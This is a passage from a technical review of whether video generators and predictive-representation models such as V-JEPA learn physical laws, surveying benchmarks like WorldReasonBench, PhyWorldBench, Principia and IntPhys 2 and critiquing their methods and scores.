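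*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version of Genie on 27 October 2026, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Google opened it to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Genie comes closer than Sora to being a world model in the strict sense, since a user can press a key and see a result. But that result may not be correct, and Google's announcements don't measure accuracy.

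Among ordinary video generators, human raters in *WorldReasonBench*, a May 2026 comparison, most preferred ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, followed by Google's Veo 3.1 Fast and Kuaishou's Kling. As of late 2026, Google also offers Gemini Omni, a more general model that creates several kinds of media.

### Solving puzzles by making videos

The best evidence that video generators can do more than make attractive footage comes from *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025). A Google DeepMind team tested Veo 3 "zero-shot", meaning on tasks it had not been specially trained for. They gave it a starting image and an instruction, then examined the eight-second video it produced. They tried 62 kinds of task, twelve times each, and found signs of abilities such as marking the edges of objects, showing which things float and working out what fits in a backpack.

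They measured seven other tasks more carefully. In one, the starting image showed a maze, and Veo had to slide a red circle along the white path to a green one without crossing a wall. Given ten attempts at each 5 × 5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of them at least once. Veo 2, released only months earlier, solved 14 per cent and failed mostly because it made illegal moves early on.

A score based on the best of ten attempts can make a model look more reliable than it is. If every maze were equally hard and each attempt had a chance p of success, the score would be:

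1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If all the mazes were equally hard, a score of 78 per cent would require only a 14 per cent chance of success on each attempt. Some mazes are harder than others, so the true average for one attempt could be higher, but a model could still score 78 per cent while failing on most attempts.

The other results were mixed. Given ten attempts, Veo 3 extracted the right number of animals from a picture up to 93 per cent of the time, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. On finding edges, Veo 3 scored 0.77, against 0.90 for a specialised program. On completing symmetrical patterns, its scores with the best and worst prompt wordings differed by 40 points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones. A model with a firm grasp of symmetry should depend less on the wording of the prompt.

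A language model may also account for part of Veo's success, because Google's service automatically uses one to rewrite the user's prompt before passing it to the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues say that the rewriter probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They also gave pictures of the mazes, symmetry puzzles and a robot navigation task to the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could not reliably solve them, so Veo itself probably contributed to those solutions.

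Gemini did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, but worse on 9 × 9 mazes. Wiedemer and colleagues take this as a sign that solving a visual problem step by step in pictures has advantages. They call this a "chain of frames", by analogy with the chain of written steps a language model uses to reason. The analogy is imperfect for a model built like Sora, because such a model does not finish one frame before starting the next. Google's image generator Nano Banana also matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes without making a video, though it failed on irregular ones.

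These results are impressive for a model that nobody trained to solve mazes. But sliding a circle through a maze tests whether the model can follow rules in a picture, and success is only weak evidence that it can simulate forces or materials. The tasks that did involve physics, such as floating and burning, were all in the less formal part of the study, where the researchers themselves judged whether each video had succeeded.

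### Gen-ViRe

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can World Simulators Reason?*, introduced a test called Gen-ViRe that compares seven generators on 72 problems. Each model made five videos per problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them from 0 to 1 against detailed criteria. Sora 2 did best, with an average of 0.560. These are its scores in each category, with those of Veo 3.1 and an older version of Seedance:

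| Category | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 | Seedance 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 0.604 | 0.440 | 0.154 |
| Algorithms and logic | 0.472 | 0.451 | 0.164 |
| Analogies | 0.483 | 0.367 | 0.083 |
| Perception | 0.496 | 0.386 | 0.171 |
| Planning | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.609 |
| Space and time | 0.537 | 0.550 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.301 |

Seedance 1.0 Pro had the highest score of the seven models on space and time, yet did very badly on abstract patterns and analogies. This would be surprising if abstract thought grew out of a grasp of movement and space. Each category had only 12 problems, so the lead on space and time may be luck, but the gap of 0.45 between Seedance and Sora 2 on abstract patterns is too large to dismiss. Training on video evidently does not automatically produce abstract reasoning.

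Sora 2 made basic errors about space and time. A dog walked through a closed glass door, and an object moved to someone without anyone touching it. Its approach to a Sudoku looked far more sophisticated. It put a question mark in an unsolved cell and then moved numbers into place, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of genuine algorithmic ability. That seems too generous, given that Veo's Sudoku solutions probably came from a language model. OpenAI used GPT to expand users' prompts for the original Sora, and if it did the same for Sora 2, the expanded prompt could have contained the answer.

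### WorldReasonBench

Mazes and Sudokus have little to do with predicting the world. *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction more directly. It gave video generators 436 starting images with prompts that often left the outcome open, such as "the person quickly pulls the tablecloth away; what happens?" Each case came with questions about what the video should show. One model answered them by examining the generated video, and another compared those answers with the expected ones.

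The main score combines two numbers:

Score = A^0.8 × D^0.2

A is the share of all questions answered correctly, and D is the average score on questions about the order and causes of events. A video that gets the final picture right but reaches it in an impossible way loses points through D.

| Area | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 Fast | Sora 2 | Best open model in each area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 43.2 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 22.9 |
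| Human behaviour | 35.9 | 35.1 | 44.7 | 22.8 |
| Logic | 31.7 | 25.7 | 25.9 | 16.4 |
| Information in the picture | 47.6 | 28.6 | 37.3 | 24.7 |
| Overall | 39.8 | 35.3 | 34.3 | 17.9 |

Seedance 2.0, the best model, gave the expected result on only 41 per cent of the questions, and on about 35 per cent of those about order and causes. The open models, whose weights anyone can download, scored less than half as high overall.

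Low scores partly reflect the test. Many situations have more than one reasonable future, and a video loses points if it shows one that differs from the answer key. The checking model also received only four frames per second, so a cup falling off a table would appear in midair in only one or two frames. Some questions also require knowledge that has little to do with physics, such as how ancient Egyptians treated their dead. There is no human score for comparison, so 39.8 does not mean 40 per cent of human ability.

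When the prompt explained what change should take place, Sora 2's accuracy rose from 35.1 to 45.4 per cent, and the open models gained between 10 and 15 points. Some gain was inevitable because the longer prompts gave away part of the answer, but the improvement also shows that the models could depict some events they had failed to predict. Even with the explanation, more than half of Sora 2's answers were wrong, so it also had trouble correctly depicting events that the prompt described.

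### Judges that reward plausible looks

Automatic judges can rate videos highly for superficial features. Wu, Cui and colleagues also had a vision-language model compare pairs of videos and pick the better one. It ranked two versions of Sora 2 first and second, while people ranked them fifth and sixth and put Seedance 2.0 first. The judge received eight frames from each video, whatever its length, so the frames from Sora's longer clips covered more events. The judge seems to have rated this as better reasoning, while it missed Seedance's smoother and more realistic motion. When people only slightly preferred one video to the other, the judge's choice matched theirs 47.5 per cent of the time.

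Its overall ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the human one. The 11 models fall into two groups of very unequal quality, six commercial and five open, and a judge that recognised the groups but ordered the models within each at random would average only slightly less, 0.75. The scores based on specific questions did much better, at 0.955.

Human preferences are also an imperfect standard. The raters scored each video for reasoning, consistency and looks, and the last two made up 60 per cent of the total. A test that agrees with these rankings therefore reflects people's overall opinion of a video, not just whether its events were correct. Measurements of physical quantities avoid some of this problem, and they show that even strong generators break physical laws.

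### Does generating video improve reasoning elsewhere?

None of these studies shows that learning to generate video made a model better at reasoning outside video. The models answered by producing pictures, and nobody tested whether they were better at mathematics or logic in text than similar models trained without video. Veo's results on mazes and Sora's on puzzles are evidence about visual ability, as are the gains in robot navigation that Tong and colleagues found from training on general video.

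In current products, much of the help goes from language models to video generators. Language models write the training captions and expand the prompts. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page credits Gemini models with the complex reasoning that helps keep a simulation coherent. Gemini models have also trained on images and video, so Genie is not relying on a text-only model. Still, Genie would depend less on Gemini for reasoning if generating video had taught it to reason well about the world.

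Video generators could also help indirectly, by giving other AI systems a place to practise. The NeurIPS summary presents Genie 3 as a source of unlimited training environments and a step towards general AI. An agent in such an environment would act and see the results, which is closer than watching footage to what Bisk and colleagues thought language learners needed. But the agent would also learn the simulator's mistakes, and getting better at moving through virtual worlds would not by itself show that it had got better at reasoning in words.

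## Physics errors in generated video

A video generator that had learned physical laws would get the physics right even in situations unlike its training data. This is hard to check in a commercial generator because its makers seldom publish the training videos. A model that shows a cup falling correctly may have trained on thousands of similar falls. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own generators from scratch on simple simulated scenes, so they knew what each model had trained on.

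### Motion inside and outside the training range

The generators had Sora's basic design, with a compressor and a network that removes noise, but at most 456 million parameters. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls bouncing off each other without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it falls. Each generator received the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast the balls are moving, and generated the other 29.

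In the training videos, the balls had a radius of 0.7 to 1.5 and a speed of 1 to 4, in a scene 10 units wide. Kang and colleagues tested the models on new videos within these ranges and on balls that were smaller, larger, slower or faster. They tracked each ball through the generated frames and calculated the error:

e = average of |v − v_true|

Here v is the ball's velocity in the generated video and v_true is its velocity in the simulator. Even the simulator's own videos have an error of about 0.010, because tracking pixels is slightly inaccurate.

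Within the training range, the models were nearly perfect. For a ball at constant speed, the smallest model had an error of 0.022 after training on 30,000 videos, and a model with 310 million parameters had an error of 0.012 after training on 3 million. Outside the range, the 310-million-parameter model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as high. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 after training on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos, and a model with 456 million parameters did no better.

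### A ball at an unseen speed

To find out what the models were doing instead of applying a law, Kang and colleagues trained one only on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4, then gave it slower ones. For example, a ball moving right at a speed of 1.5 might be at positions 2.00, 2.15 and 2.30 in the three frames the model receives, which are a tenth of a second apart. Nothing pushes the ball or slows it down, so it should keep moving 0.15 units per frame and finish at 6.65.

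In the generated videos, slow balls tended to accelerate towards the speeds in the training data. If this ball sped up to 2.5, the slowest speed in training, it would move 0.25 units per frame and finish at 9.55, almost at the far edge of the scene.

A second model was also trained on mirror images of the videos, in which balls moved left. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes showed the ball turning round after the third frame. Kang and colleagues call this "case-based" behaviour, in which the model continues a new case by imitating a similar training case. They suggest that the mirrored videos were sometimes the closest match. That can't be the whole explanation if similarity depends only on velocity, because a slow ball moving right is closer in velocity to a faster ball moving right than to any ball moving left.

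The models also seem to have copied the trained speeds only partially. In the main experiment, the unfamiliar speeds ran from 0 to 0.8 and from 4.5 to 6, and some tests changed only the ball's size. If the tests were spread evenly, a model that always switched to the nearest trained speed would have averaged an error of 0.6 or 0.7. The actual errors were mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, so the models must have kept some of the unfamiliar speed.

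They were also much better at filling gaps in the training data than at going beyond it. A model trained on balls moving at speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 tended to shift speeds in between towards one range or the other. When Kang and colleagues narrowed the gap, it mostly got them right. In collisions, too, the models did well on pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on pairs outside them.

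### Colour before shape

In another experiment, all the balls in the training videos were red and all the squares were blue. When the model then received three frames of a blue ball, the ball turned into a blue square. A red square likewise became a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests, so the model was matching cases by colour and changing the shape to fit. By comparing other pairs of properties in the same way, Kang and colleagues found this order of priority:

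colour > size > speed > shape

They suggest this happens because changing an object's colour alters nearly all of its pixels, while turning a ball into a square alters only the corners. They tested this with a red ring and a blue ball. Turning a ring into a ball changes many pixels because the middle has to be filled in, and the model sometimes kept the shape and changed the colour instead. One experiment with rings is limited evidence, but it fits how these models learn, since an object's shape or speed may affect few pixels but matter a great deal to what happens next. This is one reason LeCun prefers models that predict in a more abstract space than pixels.

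### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better when the objects were familiar and only the combination was new. Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which a red ball and four other objects fall and hit one another. The four are chosen from eight types, such as bars, jars and sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. They trained models on up to 60 combinations and tested them on ten others. Ten people judged whether each video obeyed physical laws.

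| Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal videos, familiar combinations | Abnormal videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Model size also mattered. With all 60 combinations, a smaller model produced abnormal videos 24 per cent of the time. The number of videos rose with the number of combinations, so the table doesn't show their separate effects, but Kang and colleagues think the variety of combinations matters more than the number of videos.

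This result is encouraging for video generators. Real footage covers a very wide range of speeds, sizes and objects, so many everyday scenes may be new combinations of familiar things. A generator could then be right most of the time without learning a general law. But it would be least reliable in unusual situations, where people would most want a simulator.

Models trained only on coloured shapes may lack knowledge they could have gained from real video. Kang and colleagues partly tested this by fine-tuning Stable Video Diffusion, a generator already trained on internet video, on the constant-speed task. Its error outside the range was 0.908, compared with 0.358 for a model they trained from scratch. It also did worse inside the range, so it may have adapted poorly to such simple scenes. It had evidently not learned from its earlier training that a moving ball keeps its speed, at least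 not in a form it could use here.

In the collision task, giving some models a written description of the balls' starting state did not help either. Their error stayed about the same inside the training range and rose considerably outside it.

### Early tests of released generators

Released generators have trained on far more varied footage, but their physics is harder to test because most generated scenes have no known correct answer. Physics-IQ, a test from early 2025, dealt with this by comparing generated videos pixel by pixel with real recordings of 66 scenarios. Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) point out in *PhyGround* that this method assumes each scene can continue in only one way, a weakness it shares with WorldReasonBench.

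*PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 video generators on 1,050 prompts. Human judges counted a video as a success only if it showed the right objects and event and every physical effect on a checklist. Pika 2.0 had the highest success rate, at 26.2 per cent, and LTX-Video had the lowest, at 6.2 per cent. OpenAI's Sora Turbo scored 20.8 per cent.

Those figures understate how well the models handle physics, because many videos failed by not showing the right objects or event. Pika showed both in only 52.1 per cent of its videos, and it got the physical effects right in about half of those.

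The generators were especially poor at showing sudden changes. For example, a glass that should have shattered on the floor might land intact. The 12 models succeeded 22.1 per cent of the time on 20 prompts that called for abrupt events, compared with 42.1 per cent on gentler versions. No model showed a stone falling much faster than a feather.

Gu and colleagues also wrote prompts that break the laws of physics, such as one about a glass of wine with reversed gravity. The model produced a still image of an ordinary glass. No generator succeeded on more than 4.2 per cent of such prompts. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models imitate their training data instead of understanding physics. That is plausible, but the test is not very clear evidence, since a model that had learned gravity thoroughly might also fail to reverse it. The test mainly shows that prompts have limited control over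 what the generators produce.

### Thirteen laws

Lin and colleagues divided physics into 13 laws so that a model's failures with collisions would be visible even if it handled shadows well. They had eight generators make videos from 250 prompts and recruited 459 people to rate the videos from 1 to 5. Removing careless raters left 352.

Alibaba's open model Wan2.2 and Google's Veo 3.1 tied for the best overall score, at 3.28, and LTX-2 was last with 2.56. Wan was better at solid objects and Veo at liquids. The eight models were weakest on momentum and collisions, averaging about 2.7 on each. They averaged almost 3.0 on keeping solid objects from passing through each other, and 3.2 on shadows and reflections.

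Lin and colleagues rewrote vague prompts to state what should happen. For instance, they expanded "A ball rolls across a table" to say that the ball reaches the edge, falls off and bounces. The models therefore did not need to predict the outcome, but they still had trouble showing it.

### Two objects in one video

Human ratings and comparisons with recordings don't directly measure whether a generated video obeys a physical law. This is difficult to measure because a generated video has no known scale or frame rate. If a ball seems to fall too slowly, the scene may be larger than it looks, or in slow motion. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing the motions of two objects in the same video.

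Suppose two blocks of different mass slide down ramps with the same slope and surface. Their acceleration is:

a = g (sin θ − μ cos θ)

Here g is the strength of gravity, θ is the angle of the ramp and μ measures friction. Mass does not appear in the equation, so the blocks should reach the bottom together whatever the scale or frame rate. For two quantities F₁ and F₂ that should be equal, the score is:

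S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

If one block arrives after 20 frames and the other after 30, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. Either block might look natural on its own, and the error is visible only when the two are compared.

The test covers eight kinds of motion, including falling, bouncing, rolling and swinging. Thozhiyoor and colleagues started from first frames of real experiments and generated over 4,000 videos with six models. All six scored around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality, but their physics scores were much lower:

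| Generator | Friction | Falling | Pendulum | Momentum | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 14 billion | 0.709 | 0.540 | 0.519 | 0.017 | 0.419 |
| Gemini Omni | 0.852 | 0.295 | 0.554 | 0.054 | 0.409 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.387 | 0.524 | 0.343 | 0.000 | 0.379 |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion | 0.307 | 0.220 | 0.346 | 0.067 | 0.205 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 14 billion | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.015 | 0.199 |
| Cosmos 2.5, 2 billion | 0.078 | 0.378 | 0.205 | 0.074 | 0.148 |

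The momentum scores are suspiciously low, at below 0.08. In that test, balls roll down a ramp and hit two blocks, and the score is the share of scenes in which the correct block slides further. A generator that moved the blocks by random distances would be right about half the time. The much lower scores suggest that something else usually went wrong. Perhaps the balls did not push the blocks at all, which would still be a physics error but not necessarily one about momentum.

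Thozhiyoor and colleagues also say that larger networks are not more physically consistent, but their results contradict this as a general claim. The larger model had the higher overall score in both families, and the larger Wan model scored twice as high as the smaller one. A fairer conclusion is that size helps unevenly, since the larger Cosmos model did worse than the smaller one on three of the eight kinds of motion.

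### Spotting the errors

Models appear to have trouble recognising correct physics as well as generating it. Thozhiyoor and colleagues showed four vision-language models real recordings and simulated videos, some of which were deliberately made to break the expected relation, and asked whether each video was consistent with it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 67 per cent of the time. The other three scored between 50 and 55 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent if half the videos were inconsistent.

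Gemini 3 Flash was right 89.5 per cent of the time about springs, where a single frame shows how far each weight has stretched its spring. It was right only 46.5 per cent of the time about a solid and a hollow cylinder rolling down a ramp, where it had to judge how much later one should arrive. This fits the earlier evidence that vision-language models are poor at extracting precise visual detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro is generally more capable than Flash but scored lower overall, so general reasoning ability did not translate into spotting these errors. Thozhiyoor and colleagues give no human score, and people might also miss a small difference in arrival times.

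### Forty experiments

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, extended measurement beyond mechanics to light, liquids, melting, electricity and magnetism. They gave eight generators the same starting image and instructions for each of 40 experiments and made four videos per experiment with each model, 1,280 in all. Software then measured angles, water levels or times and compared them with what physics requires. A vision-language model also rated each video's consistency, meaning whether the objects stayed recognisable and the experiment was visible. The final score is:

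S = 0.15 × consistency + 0.85 × physics

If consistency is below 80 out of 100, the physics part counts as zero. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 did best with an average of 57.76, and CogVideoX 1.5, an older and smaller model, did worst with 18.81. The scores varied enormously between experiments:

| Experiment | Best model | Worst model | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 99.0 | 93.1 | 96.5 |
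| Light reflecting off a mirror | 96.2 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| Free fall | 34.5 | 18.0 | 26.6 |
| Collision of equal masses | 26.1 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Floating ice melting | 95.6 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside, melting | 15.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 |

Free fall is the most informative result because every video of it passed the consistency check. Consistency alone was worth 12 to 15 points, so the average physics score must have been only about 14 to 17 out of 100. The videos showed an object falling, but the distance it fell did not grow with the square of the time as it should.

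The two ice experiments show how a generator can predict a water level correctly without applying the physics that determines it. When plain floating ice melts, the water level stays the same. When the ice contains a stone, the level drops, because the stone sinks and displaces less water than it did while floating with the ice. Seedance scored 95.6 on the plain ice, but every model, including Seedance, got a physics score of zero on the ice with the stone. A model that tends to keep the water level unchanged would produce this pattern. That tendency would also help with connected vessels, where the water only has to settle at one height.

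Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on 480 simple animations with correct physics. These scored 97.5 on average, so the software works on clean pictures, though it may make more mistakes on realistic video.

Scores in *PhyGround* and *Principia* were lowest where objects hit each other, and the collision of equal masses was among the ten hardest of Gao and colleagues' 40 experiments. Yet Kang's small models handled collisions almost perfectly within their training range, so models of this design can learn collisions from enough examples. Real footage may be harder to learn from because each kind of impact is rare, brief and different from the others.

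### People, prompts and judges

People also misjudge physics. Aristotle thought that heavier things fall faster, although he had a body and had watched things fall all his life. Many people would probably get the stone in the ice wrong too. Tests like these may therefore set too high a standard for judging whether generators understand physics as well as people do.

But people rarely make the strangest errors that generators do. They don't expect a rolling ball to turn round by itself or become a square. And if a company says that its model simulates the world, the model should match the world, not people's beliefs about it. The objection also raises a problem for grounding theories. If a lifetime of seeing and handling objects leaves people with wrong ideas about falling, sensory experience does not automatically teach physical laws, and people can reason well about other things without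 knowing those laws.

Ambiguous prompts can make a reasonable video look wrong in Physics-IQ. Lin and colleagues reduced this problem by stating the outcome, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues avoided much of it because their relations hold at any scale or speed. However, Thozhiyoor and colleagues used an image editor to remove strings and release mechanisms from the starting frames. An unsupported ball in mid-air is unlike most real footage, so it may have caused the generators to make errors. A picture also can't establish that two ramps are equally slippery, although it is natural to assume they are when they look identical.

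AI judges can rate a video's physics too low or too high. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, people rated the reflection of a teapot turning in front of a mirror 4.7 out of 5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1. In another, people gave a thrown frisbee 1 for gravity, while Gemini gave it 5. A smaller model that Lin and colleagues trained on human ratings came much closer to people's average scores, with a bias of 3.3 per cent against Gemini's 16.6. But this measure compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

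Human judges are not very reliable on single videos either. When Gao and colleagues compared people's ratings of two videos of the same experiment, the raters agreed on which was better, or that the two were equal, only 57 per cent of the time. Averages over many ratings are much more consistent. When Lin and colleagues split their raters randomly into two halves, both ranked the eight generators in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. Judges' errors can therefore explain odd scores for individual videos, but not the low scores overall, or the results of Kang, Thozhiyoor and Gao, whose physics scores came mainly from measurement.

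Scores are also rising. Seedance 2.5 scored three times as high as CogVideoX 1.5 on the same 40 experiments, though part of the difference may come from CogVideoX's small size. Pika's 26 per cent in 2025 and Seedance's 58 points in 2026 do not form a trend, because the tests are too different to compare directly. It would be unwise to claim that video generators will never learn a particular physical law. Kang's results suggest that they will improve fastest where developers can supply more varied footage, and more slowly in situations unlike any footage.

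### Missing knowledge or faulty rendering

Kang's models are unlikely to have learned the physics and merely failed to draw it accurately. When the researchers passed correct videos of a moving ball through the compressor and back, the error rose only from 0.0099 to 0.0105, so the compressor could reproduce the right motion. The models also drew balls accurately at the speeds they had trained on. They went wrong when they had to predict how an unfamiliar case would continue, so they lacked a general rule.

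The answer is less clear for released generators. One reason, as *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, is that an apple may fall in a video only because the prompt said it would. But stating the outcome fixed only some of the errors, as on WorldReasonBench. When Gu and colleagues added physical effects to the prompts for seven open models, the average success rate rose only from about 12.9 to 15.3 per cent. In Lin and colleagues' test, the best models still scored only 3.28 out of 5. Much of the trouble must therefore lie in producing the event rather than predicting it.

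The problem involves more than drawing. To show a glass shattering, a model needs to know how cracks spread and where the pieces go, and the prompt "the glass shatters" supplies none of this. A generator can also draw a falling object smoothly and realistically but give it the wrong acceleration, which looks more like a gap in knowledge than a drawing error.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by examining the models' internal numbers. If they could read a ball's correct speed from those numbers while the video showed the wrong speed, the error would come from turning knowledge into pictures. Thozhiyoor and colleagues cite studies that found some information about depth and motion inside such models, so the models may have part of the knowledge. The evidence so far suggests that released generators have learned many regularities about how things usually move, but often lack the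 exact rules behind them and sometimes produce videos that don't reflect even what they have learned. Zidan and colleagues similarly conclude that video generators capture patterns associated with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws.

Language models have an advantage here that grounding theories did not predict. Textbooks state that blocks of different mass slide down the same ramp together, and a model trained on text can learn this as a rule that covers every mass. A model trained on video has to infer the rule from particular blocks on particular ramps. Kang's models, which trained only on videos of balls, up to 3 million of them, did not learn even the simple rule that a moving ball keeps its speed.

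## Replies that pixel prediction and passive viewing are the wrong test

Grounding theorists can reply that video generators break physical laws because developers train them the wrong way. LeCun argues that predicting every pixel wastes a model's capacity on details nobody could predict, and that a model should instead predict an abstract representation of what comes next. Others argue that a learner has to act and see what follows, not just watch. Researchers have tested some predictions that follow from each reply.

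### Predicting a representation

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a vector that a network produces to represent its input. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version for video, which LeCun co-wrote at Meta. Training repeats these steps:

1. Software cuts a clip into blocks, each 16 × 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
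2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A predictor receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts a vector for each hidden block.
4. A second encoder processes the whole clip, and its vectors for the hidden blocks serve as the correct answers.

The loss measures how far the predictions are from those answers:

L = ‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, m marks the hidden positions and y is the whole clip. P is the predictor, and E and Ē are the two encoders.

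Suppose the hidden blocks show a dog coming out from behind a tree. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the dog's fur accurately, while a JEPA only has to match the second encoder's vectors, which may leave out the fur. Training therefore favours encoders that keep what is predictable and drop the rest.

The danger is that the representations collapse. If both encoders gave every block the same vector, the predictor would always be right and the loss would be zero, but the model would have learned nothing. A pixel predictor can't fail in this way because the footage fixes its targets. To prevent collapse, V-JEPA 2's training never adjusts the second encoder directly to reduce the loss. Its weights θ̄ slowly follow the first encoder's weights θ instead:

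θ̄ ← α · θ̄ + (1 − α) · θ

This works in practice, although a constant vector would still give zero loss. Newer models penalise collapse explicitly. In Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, the loss is:

L = L_prediction + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The second term is small when the vectors Z are spread out in a bell-shaped cloud. Identical vectors have no spread, so collapse now raises the loss.

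LeCun's case against predicting pixels is stronger for some models than for others. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports blurry predictions from a model that must give a single answer, because the answer with the lowest expected error is an average of the possible outcomes. Generators like Sora largely avoid this by producing one possible outcome at a time. Only a comparison of what the two kinds of model learn can settle whether generators still waste too much capacity on detail.

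### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about physics by showing them possible events and impossible ones, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring how long they look. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model predicts vectors for the coming frames, and its "surprise" is the difference between those vectors and the ones its encoder produces for the actual frames. A model gets a pair of videos right if its surprise is greater for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

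V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of simple animations, and 66 and 62 per cent on two other tests. A model trained to reconstruct pixels and two vision-language models did little better than untrained networks. On a private set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA matched or beat people on every property tested.

This is good evidence that a model can learn something about objects by watching. A version trained on only 128 hours of different videos, repeated many times, scored over 70 per cent on every property considered. That result fits poorly with LeCun's argument from the volume of data a child sees. But V-JEPA learned mainly that objects persist and keep their shape. When Garrido and colleagues analysed a smaller version more closely, they found no significant advantage over untrained networks on solidity or collisions.

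### IntPhys 2

Much of the same Meta team then built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), from 1,416 videos with realistic lighting, complex scenes and, in many cases, a moving camera. The videos come in sets of four, arranged so that an outcome possible in one pair is impossible in the other. For example, a ball should roll straight on if the path is clear but not if a brick is in the way. A model that simply predicted one kind of motion better would score 50 per cent.

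| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA's near-perfect score on the original test evidently did not reflect a general understanding of objects. On the held-out videos, V-JEPA 2 was only 0.3 points ahead of Gemini, which answers in text. V-JEPA 2's small lead on the main set may be partly luck, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

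The original test also gives LeCun less support than Garrido's comparison suggested. Cosmos is a generator that works on compressed video, as Sora does, yet it scored almost as high as V-JEPA 2.

Two studies avoided the surprise measure by training simple classifiers on a model's internal vectors to tell possible from impossible events. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, got 57.9 per cent accuracy on IntPhys 2 from V-JEPA 2 and 49.2 per cent from a model that reconstructs pixels. But *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that three video generators did about as well as models like V-JEPA 2, all scoring roughly 55 to 68 per cent. Predicting representations may therefore teach a model more physics than older pixel prediction does, but it has no clear advantage over modern video generation on this test.

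### What surprise measures

A high prediction error doesn't necessarily mean that a model has detected an impossible event. Hristov and colleagues animated a ball dropping towards either a solid platform or a gap. In some videos the ball stopped at the height of the platform, and in others it kept falling. V-JEPA 2's error was higher when the ball stopped, with or without a platform. When the platform was there, the error was therefore higher for the correct outcome than for a ball passing through a solid object.

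This can't explain V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on the original IntPhys, because those videos also come in balanced sets of four. It does fit Garrido's finding that V-JEPA was weak on solidity.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, checked whether the extra error appears where the impossible event happens. For a V-JEPA model trained on video from infants' head cameras, the error over the whole picture and the error at the event gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the model got the right answer only because of errors elsewhere in the picture. But this was an early saved copy of the model, and it got only 66 pairs right by the usual whole-picture measure, worse than guessing. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs. The result supports checking where errors occur, but it doesn't show that well-trained models succeed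 for the wrong reasons.

### Planning with a robot arm

The evidence for predicting representations is better in robotics. Assran and colleagues first trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video, with the arm's movements as an extra input. To plan, the model receives a photo of the goal and looks for the actions a that minimise:

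‖P(a; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here s is the arm's position, z represents the current view and z_goal represents the photo. The planner tries many random sequences of actions, keeps those whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and samples new sequences near those. The robot carries out the first action, and the planner starts again.

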